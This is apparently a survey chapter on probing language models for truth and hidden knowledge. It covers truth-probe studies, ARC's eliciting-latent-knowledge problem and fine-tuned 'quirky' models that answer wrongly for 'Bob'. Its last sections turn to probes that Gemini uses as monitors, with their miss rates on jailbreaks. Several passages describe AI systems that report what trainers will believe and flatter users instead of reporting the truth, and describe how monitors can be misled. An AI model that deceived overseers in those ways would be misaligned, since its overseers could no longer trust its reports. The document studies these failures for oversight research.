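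Interchange interventions test the network's behaviour as well as what an outsider can read from it, which seems to answer the doubts about probes. But researchers have to choose a family of alignment maps, and most choose linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map will match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was still 100 percent.

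As in the factoring example, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable itself if the hidden states still distinguish the inputs. When mapping back to hidden states, it can select one that makes the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm predicts, as long as such a state exists. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

A map restricted to linear functions could miss an algorithm that the network does carry out, much as linear probes missed the Othello board when the labels were black and white. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network would at least expose the failure they describe, as random encoders do for probes.

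The problem is less severe when researchers do not fit the map to the result they are testing. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their lens from average effects on the model's output before they chose any exchange, so they could not have fitted it to the fact that spiders have eight legs and ants have six. Amnesic probing is an intermediate case, because it trains its probes on labels for the property but not on the model's performance after the deletion.

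## Probing language models for facts and truth

A probe can often learn to identify a sentence's tense from its words and some grammar, but it cannot learn from labelled sentences about other cities whether Lyon is in France. If a linear probe classifies such statements correctly, it must be using information from the language model or some other difference between the true and false statements. Most disputes about truth probes concern those other differences.

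### The usual experiment

*LUMOS* follows the standard design. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own mistakes where possible. At each layer, it trains a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It chooses the layer on a development set and uses the probe's score on held-out questions as a measure of retained knowledge.

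*LUMOS* uses OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each entity occurs in it. For entities that occur only once, the seven-billion-parameter model had a linear-probe score of 84 percent but answered 54 percent of four-option questions correctly. *LUMOS* concludes that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express.

These two percentages measure different things. The probe score is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers, and it leaves out the incorrect ones. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.84, right or wrong, would also score 84 percent. *LUMOS* reports a better comparison as well, using SAPLMA, a small non-linear classifier that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. It scores all four options from the model's hidden states and picks the highest, so guessing gets 25 percent, as it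 does for the model. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Questions | Model's answers | Linear-probe score | SAPLMA's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Entities seen once | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| Current events, all | 47.5 | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| Current events, filtered | 32.9 | 64.3 | 52.9 |

The linear probe scores slightly higher on entities seen once than on frequent ones, whereas SAPLMA scores 15 points lower on entities seen once. SAPLMA's result is more believable, and its classifier still scores 22 points higher than the model on rare entities.

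However, SAPLMA is also 20 points ahead in the last row. The questions in that row are about events after the models' cutoff date, and the researchers had removed every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once when asked without options. The model is very unlikely to have stored many of these answers, though earlier knowledge may help with stories that began before the cutoff. A classifier can apparently beat the model by 20 points without reading a stored fact, perhaps by recognizing implausible options. This doesn't happen with every kind of question, since SAPLMA was less than one point ahead on news-quiz questions filtered the same way.

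### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that puts a probe and the model's own output on the same scale. They take a question, a set of plausible answers and any method S of scoring an answer with information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to S, is

K = pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

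If the question has several wordings, K is the average over them. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

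Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers. The third column is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the fourth is the probability that it replies that the answer is correct when asked.

| Answer | Correct | Generating it | Judging it correct | Probe |
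|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the probe shows that Gemma knows the answer perfectly. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so an ordinary true-or-false classifier based on it would have rejected all six answers. It also puts "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on their size or the gaps between them.

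Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma and two other models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct one if it hadn't come up, and had another language model mark the answers. As their probe, they used a logistic regression on the hidden state for a question and answer together.

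The probe gave a higher K than all three external methods in each of the twelve combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40 percent higher in relative terms than the best external method's (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best external method was always asking the model whether an answer is correct, so some knowledge that looks hidden when a model writes an answer is available when it judges one.

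For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. The figure is 7.2 percent when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

In practice, the probe improved the models' answers much less than these results might suggest. The models' default answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time. The probe can therefore identify a correct answer that the model never generates only if someone supplies it.

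### Could the probe have learned correctness itself?

Gekhman and colleagues kept the probe from succeeding by memorizing facts from its training data. They removed test questions from that data. In questions about marriages, the label for one spouse gives away the other, so they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

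Gekhman and colleagues also worried that a probe might learn which answers the model assigns high probability instead of which are correct. Researchers often invent the wrong answers, and a model may assign invented answers low probability whether or not it knows the right one, so Gekhman and colleagues took their wrong answers from the model's own samples. The cases in which the model never generated the correct answer are good evidence that the probe did not follow likelihood, because a probe that did would have ranked that answer near the bottom.

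A probe might also detect only whether the model knows the answer to a question, not which answer is right. To discourage this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mainly on questions the model could answer, with one correct and one incorrect answer for each. Comparing answers to the same question also keeps general confidence from affecting the result, because it would raise every answer's score equally.

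The probe could also have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries, which is harder to rule out. In training, every correct answer matched the entry in the database from which the questions came, while the model generated the incorrect ones at a setting that makes its output more random. In testing, the correct answers that the researchers added by hand also came from the database. This preference can't easily explain the whole result, because incorrect answers can be well-formed names too. On the spouse questions, the counts of marked answers imply more than 200 different answers per question, so picking one at random would put the right person first less than 1 percent of the time. But a preference for well-formed names, combined with clues about nationality or period, could do better than that, and training the same probe on an untrained network, or on the answer text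 alone, would show by how much.

The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the external methods had no training. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tried three. A small classifier trained on the model's output probabilities for the same 2,000 questions would be a fairer competitor. The probe does not seem to need many labels, though, since it did almost as well with 1,000 questions.

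All four relations appear in both training and testing, so the results show that the probe can recognize correct spouses and manufacturers after training on other spouses and manufacturers. They don't show whether the probe detects something that correct answers have in common across subjects. The definition averages over different wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one wording to limit cost.

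### Consistency without labels

Labels are what allow a probe to learn the wrong thing, and for some questions nobody has them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". One of the two must be right. The method trains a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

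loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make that term zero, so the second term penalizes indecision. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.05. For two outputs of 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25.

A probe could also reach zero loss by giving 1 to every text that ends in "yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "no". To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average "yes" state from each "yes" state and the average "no" state from each "no" state. After training, the estimated probability that the answer is yes is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a consistent probe has the same loss when its answers are reversed.

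Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do a great many other things. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues prove this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), and the proof is short. Let g assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all, for example according to whether the question has more than ten words. Consider the probe with

p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g

The first term of the loss is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either g or 1 − g is zero. The probe's answer to the question is g. Every way of dividing the questions into two groups therefore corresponds to a probe with a perfect score, and only one of these probes reports the truth.

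The proof allows any probe, but the method uses a linear one, which excludes most of these solutions. The probe's output must be high on "yes" and low on "no" for questions with g = 1, and the reverse for questions with g = 0. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden states already contain the XOR of g and the answer, like the product of two units in the earlier example. One might hope that networks compute this combination for truth and little else.

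Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest that unsupervised probes do not reliably find the truth. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the probes tended to learn which word had been added. When the prompt included a character's opinion about the question, the probes could learn the opinion instead of the answer. A character's opinions can be perfectly consistent, so a probe that tracks them can achieve as low a loss as one that tracks the truth. Training with supervised labels at least penalizes a probe for following a wrong opinion.

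### Statements with "not"

Supervised truth probes have a similar weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed to generalize to negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Someone who can tell that "Paris is in France" is true should also be able to tell that "Paris is not in France" is false.

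In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated this kind of test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. By the fourth layer, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they nearly always scored the false statement above the true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well.

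An account of the hidden state by Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) helps explain the reversal. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the part of the state related to truth is

h = t·u + t·s·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions. For affirmative statements this is t(u + v), so a probe trained on them will point roughly along u + v. Its output on a negated statement is then

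(u + v) · t(u − v) = t(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

This has the wrong sign if v is longer than u. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the v direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and u about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent. In the later layers, u dominated.

Poulis and colleagues interpret v as a surface feature connected with whether the statement contains a negation. In this dataset, though, t·s is +1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it isn't, whatever the sentence claims. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so t·s is −1. The early probes may therefore be detecting whether the two names go together, which a model could learn from seeing them in the same texts. That association is some knowledge of geography, but not knowledge that the sentence is true.

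Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, question Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. They suggest that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and they tested this with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao's group found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker transfer to general question-answering tests. Poulis and colleagues themselves got opposite results at different layers of the same model, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth that survives negation.

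Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue for such a representation in *The Geometry of Truth*, which first appeared in 2023. They probed hidden states that they had found to influence the model's output, and their probes carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the states along the directions they had found. Unlike the negation tests, this is evidence that the model uses the representation. But they studied only factual statements, and only at selected layers.

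### From equations to cities

Training a probe on something unrelated to cities is a better way to check whether it only detects names that often go together. Poulis and colleagues trained one on 700 equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", in which the false results were off by at most 10. At layer 25, they tested it on affirmative statements about cities, negated statements, and conjunctions about which countries two cities are in. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 across the three sets, so it was at least 0.88 on each. A probe that favored names that go together would have failed on the negated statements. This is some of the best evidence that a linear probe can detect something close to truth in general.

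A probe trained on simple city statements did much worse on harder claims, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on counts over two cities didn't help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on such lists, so the model's states contained information about truth that the two-city probe missed. Performance began to fall at lists of three, where comparing two facts is no longer enough.

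Multi-step arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers, so their results don't show whether the models failed to compute the truth or the probe failed to read it. They also could not rule out an effect of length, since harder statements are longer.

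The wording of the prompt also affects the directions that probes find. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for city statements became almost perpendicular to those found without a question. Transfer from one-step equations to city statements rose to an AUROC of 1.0. However, the probe then reads the state just before the model answers, so it may be detecting a "yes" or "no" that the model has already computed. That would be less interesting evidence of hidden knowledge, because anyone could get the answer by letting the model finish.

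Rewording statements can also make it harder for probes to separate true ones from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements to look less and less like the text the models had trained on. The separation got worse with all three probing methods, in every model and dataset they tried, though some topics, including marketing and sociology, held up better than others. They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to training data. If a model's own answers also got worse on the same statements, the probes correctly detected that it no longer recognized the facts, but if its answers stayed right, the probes were at fault.

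These findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. A probe trained on equations can classify statements about cities even though a probe trained on short lists fails on longer ones, because the first pair of tasks may share a direction while the second pair does not. The conclusions differ mainly on whether to describe a model that uses different directions for different subjects as having one notion of truth or several.

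### One direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general truth directions and specific ones. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

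Probes trained on the five kinds of statement could hardly detect lies told to please a user, however. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a made-up biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 in telling cases where the model switched to that answer from cases where it kept its original one.

The probes did no better on a dataset in which the model was told to play a dishonest person. True statements count as lies in this dataset because the user expects false ones. Probes trained on it scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, which would be expected if they had partly learned ordinary truth with the labels reversed.

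A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain merely fail to find it. They are right that failed transfer can't prove that no such direction exists, but success in joint training is also weak evidence that the domains have anything in common. Suppose a hidden state has two components. In one domain, the first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 0. In the other domain, the roles are reversed. A probe that adds the two components is right every time in both domains, even though each domain represents truth in a different component. This model's hidden states have 8,192 components, which leaves room for many such arrangements. Showing that a direction is general requires showing that it works in a domain that wasn't used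 to find it.

Poulis and colleagues cite Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single task failed to generalize to others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved generalization.

Ying and colleagues also report that one measure of similarity between two probes predicts how well one will work on the other's domain with an R² of 0.98. Ordinary cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors gives 0.56. The better measure weights each direction by how much the test states vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. One of the probes is already almost perfect on that data, so a probe whose outputs correlate with it will also be accurate. The result is more useful as a warning that two probes' we ​​ights can look unrelated even when the probes largely agree.

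A probe's weights fit only the model whose states it was trained on, so testing whether a result holds for other models requires new probes. Poulis and colleagues trained them for four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Ying and colleagues for Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the four kinds of statement other than ethics detected lies told to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. They suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter their users. The drop shows that these lies became less like the falsehoods the probes were trained on in the hidden states, but not that this caused the flattery. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiments, moving states along domain-specific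 directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while moving them along the general direction made it slightly worse.

### What "the model knows p" can mean

The same words recur in training and test data, but the same facts need not, so a probe for truth is less likely to succeed by memorizing than by using patterns in the dataset, such as how correct answers are written or which names occur together. Testing the probe on a topic excluded from training controls for these patterns, as random tags controlled for memorized words. For example, a probe trained only on equations has not learned patterns specific to statements about cities.

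This suggests a more demanding test. Under it, a model knows p, relative to a layer, a kind of prompt and a probe family, if a probe trained on other topics scores p above plausible alternatives in several wordings and reverses the order when the statements are negated. Gekhman and colleagues use demanding alternatives, because the wrong answers come from the model itself, but they use one wording and the same four relations throughout. Poulis and colleagues change the topic and negate the statements, but they do not check each fact against the errors that the model being probed tends to make.

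A probe could fail this test even if the model knows which statements are true. The probe trained on lists of two cities failed on lists of five, although another linear probe could tell true from false in the same hidden states. Training on more topics makes such a failure less likely. Researchers can also train a second probe on the new topic to check whether the topic's true and false statements differ in the hidden states, but that probe could again learn patterns specific to it.

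Like a control task, the held-out-topic test is informative only for probes that contain no facts of their own, which excludes verbalizers. Holding out topics also cannot remove a cue that correlates with truth in every topic. For example, on facts that well-informed people get right, a direction that tracked what those people believe would pass as easily as one that tracked what is true.

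## What an overseer can learn from a probe

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check even a probe trained without labels. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking an AI system's work, wants answers to questions that people can't check. She can label only the questions they can check, so she has to train her probe on those and then use it on the others, where nobody can measure its accuracy.

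### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault's defences are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good. A predictor that gets such a video right must somehow have taken the tampering into account.

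ARC's baseline proposal is to train a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The training questions come from simple situations in which people are sure what happened. A probe is a small reporter for one question, and Christiano and colleagues also consider single-question reporters.

They then describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in training. They suppose that the predictor and people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A direct translator computes the human variable from the predictor's variables by finding the point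 where the diamond is. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | in the room | in the room | in the room |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | gone | gone | gone |
| Theft that no person could detect | none that anyone can trust | gone | in the room |

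Training loss depends only on the labelled cases, so the direct translator cannot get a lower loss than the human simulator. If people mislabel some of those cases, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves versions of both points. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is what the paper calls an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training situations, training still risks producing an evaluation simulator when the method doesn't favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Restricting the reporter is one way to make the method favor some of these agents over others.

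### Penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator. They count a penalty as failing if they can describe one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which training would still produce a bad reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but don't show that it would usually fail.

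A penalty on complexity can favor a human simulator over a direct translator if the predictor's concepts are far enough from human ones. The reason for the penalty is that the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the dictionary can grow as training makes the predictor larger and its concepts less like ours. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of physical fields and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and people. With enough such layers, the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of human reasoning, even for a single question.

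Penalizing computation time might work better, because a human simulator has to reason through the whole situation for each question, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The counterexample is again a very large predictor. If it has ten trillion variables, just looking up the relevant ones may take longer than imitating a person, as long as the training questions aren't too hard for a person-like reasoner. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the one about complexity. They leave open whether a clever set of training questions could make human simulation slower than direct translation.

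Another penalty relies on a direct translator being specific to one predictor. The translator might compare the predictor's 38th variable with its 187th, and it would produce nonsense if those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the videos and the actions, so it works with many different predictors. ARC proposes penalizing reporters according to the logarithm of the number of predictors they work with. A bad reporter could get around this by memorizing a description of the intended predictor, simulating a human for that one, and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorizing the description takes extra parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics, for example, can have a huge number of variables and still be simple to describe because they all follow the same few laws.

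A linear probe already has the limits that the first two penalties encourage, since it has few weights and does very little arithmetic. It is too simple to watch a video and reason about it as a person would, so it cannot be the kind of human simulator ARC describes. It cannot be a complicated direct translator either, which is why weak probes can miss information.

### A simpler way to please the trainer

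However, a bad reporter does not have to contain its own model of people. In his earlier essay on inaccessible information, Christiano describes an "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answer will get the lowest training loss. If asked whether Alice is happy, a model following this policy would in effect answer the question of which reply would sound most believable to the person asking.

Christiano argues that this policy may be simpler than honest reporting. A model that predicts human behaviour well can already work out which answers people will accept, so the policy needs only an instruction to answer that question instead of the one asked. Honest reporting needs the whole "last mile" from the model's picture of Alice's mind to an answer. A weak model would carry out the instrumental policy badly because it could not predict how its trainers judge answers. Once the model can predict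 this well, the policy should do at least as well in training as honest reporting. Christiano adds that the policy may be at a disadvantage because working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes more computation than just reporting the truth. He calls the argument "pretty informal".

Limiting a probe's capacity stops it from learning a task from scratch, but not from reading a different quantity that the model already represents. If the model has computed what people would believe about the diamond, a linear probe may be able to read that as easily as the truth.

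A small example shows how training might choose between them. Let t be +1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't, and let b be +1 if people would believe it is there and −1 otherwise. Suppose the hidden state is (t, 3b), so that the belief has three times the scale of the truth. A linear probe computes

w₁t + 3w₂b

On every labelled case t equals b, so the output is (w₁ + 3w₂)t, and all probes with the same w₁ + 3w₂ give identical outputs. The weights (10, 0) use only the truth, t, but (1, 3) gives the same outputs with smaller weights, so training with a penalty on large weights selects (1, 3), whose output is t + 9b. When a thief has fooled the camera, t is −1 and b is +1, so the output is 8 and the probe classifies the diamond as safe.

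If the truth had the larger scale, the same procedure would have favoured the truth, so the result depends on how the model arranges its information. Held-out accuracy on labelled questions is perfect in both cases. Control tasks and description length cannot distinguish the two, because both are calculated from the same labels. ARC's penalty on probes that work with many predictors would make little difference, since a probe that reads a belief from one model's hidden states is as specific to that model as one that reads the truth.

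Language models represent what people believe, at least in simple stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B to estimate how likely a statement is from a particular character's point of view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar experiments with stories in which the protagonist believes something the reader knows is false. Moving the model's internal states along the probe's directions changed its performance on tests about beliefs, including tests the probe was not trained on. The survey also reports that models represent the all-knowing reader's view more stably than other people's beliefs, which shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt. This is mildly encouraging because an unstable quantity is harder for a probe to follow by accident, but nobody has shown that the difference will persist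 in more capable models.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

The closest experiment to ARC's problem is by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". (These are not the sender and recipient in the coding game.) In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich.

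Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the quarter of Alice's questions that were easiest and tested them on the quarter of Bob's that were hardest. The easy questions stand for those that an overseer can label, and Bob's hard ones for those on which she can trust neither people nor the model's output. The researchers had the right answers to all of them, so they could measure how well the probes did. They report the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

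share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, belongs to a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions. These are the averages for Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | Trained on | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
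| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | all questions | 15% |

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79. It recovered 89 percent of the gap when the test questions were Bob's but not especially hard. On two datasets, the floor and the ceiling were too close together for the share of the gap recovered to be very informative. On the others, the best method's share ranged from 92 percent for the hemisphere questions to 40 percent for a set of science questions. The last row is disappointing for methods that need no labels, because their main attraction is that researchers can train them directly on the hard questions.

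The labels in this experiment were ambiguous, much as ARC describes. Alice's answers are both correct and what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. When the model was answering as Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend probing the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on its training task as at any other. An overseer could apply this rule without labels for the hard questions.

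The rule resembles another of ARC's penalties, on reporters that depend on the last things the predictor computes. The predictor must compute what happened to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, so a reporter that reads early variables might have only the truth available. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. The predictor can therefore compute what people will believe before it computes what is true.

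The experiment is good evidence that a restricted probe can track the truth when a model's output does not. It is weaker evidence about human simulators, because the alternatives to the truth were the model's output and Bob's crude rule, and neither is what a well-informed person would believe. Bob's mistakes also came from lightly modifying a model that had already learned the facts. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead of a small added set, the best method's share fell from 76 to 69 percent, averaged over all but the largest model. The models had also been trained to give correct answers as Alice, apparently to hard questions as well as easy ones, whereas the predictor in the vault is never trained to report undetectable theft.

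### Probes that follow a more prominent feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested elicitation methods on questions that contain something more prominent than the truth. One method was a linear probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder tasks. Most of the others used no labels, and a few combined label-free training with labelled easy examples.

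Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. They suggest that agreement is the most salient of these features to the model, which would be a problem for an overseer because agreement is close to what a human simulator reports.

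The results were worse on political statements from a fact-checking site. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are correct, in which case no probe could have extracted that knowledge. An overseer could not have told, because the probes would still have given her answers. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the judgments as to the maths. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed in actual use, because the people who most need these methods have no labels to test them with.

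Methods that use no labels do not avoid the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its label-free method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. Such methods find what is prominent in the model, which may not be what the overseer wanted.

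Other recent work has changed the secret or the reporter. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to keep a word secret, as in the tests of activation oracles, and recovered the word both by prompting and by examining the model's internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what it knows, so the reporter has direct access to the model's states. Researchers can check a method on a hidden word because they know the answer, but for the same reason the test does not show whether the method would report the truth when its trainers believe something false.

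### Predicting and attributing

An overseer may use a probe as a monitor, to predict something she cares about, such as whether a request is malicious. Or she may use it to show that the model knew something, for instance that its code was unsafe when it called the code safe. A monitor only has to predict reliably, so it does no harm if the probe has itself learned part of the task.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are monitors of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has put into public versions of Gemini. The alternative is to have another language model read every request, which can double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses hidden states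 Gemini has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier.

Kramár and colleagues tried linear probes, MLP probes and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. They compared the probes with language models that were given the text of the request. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

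| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring 10-token window | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

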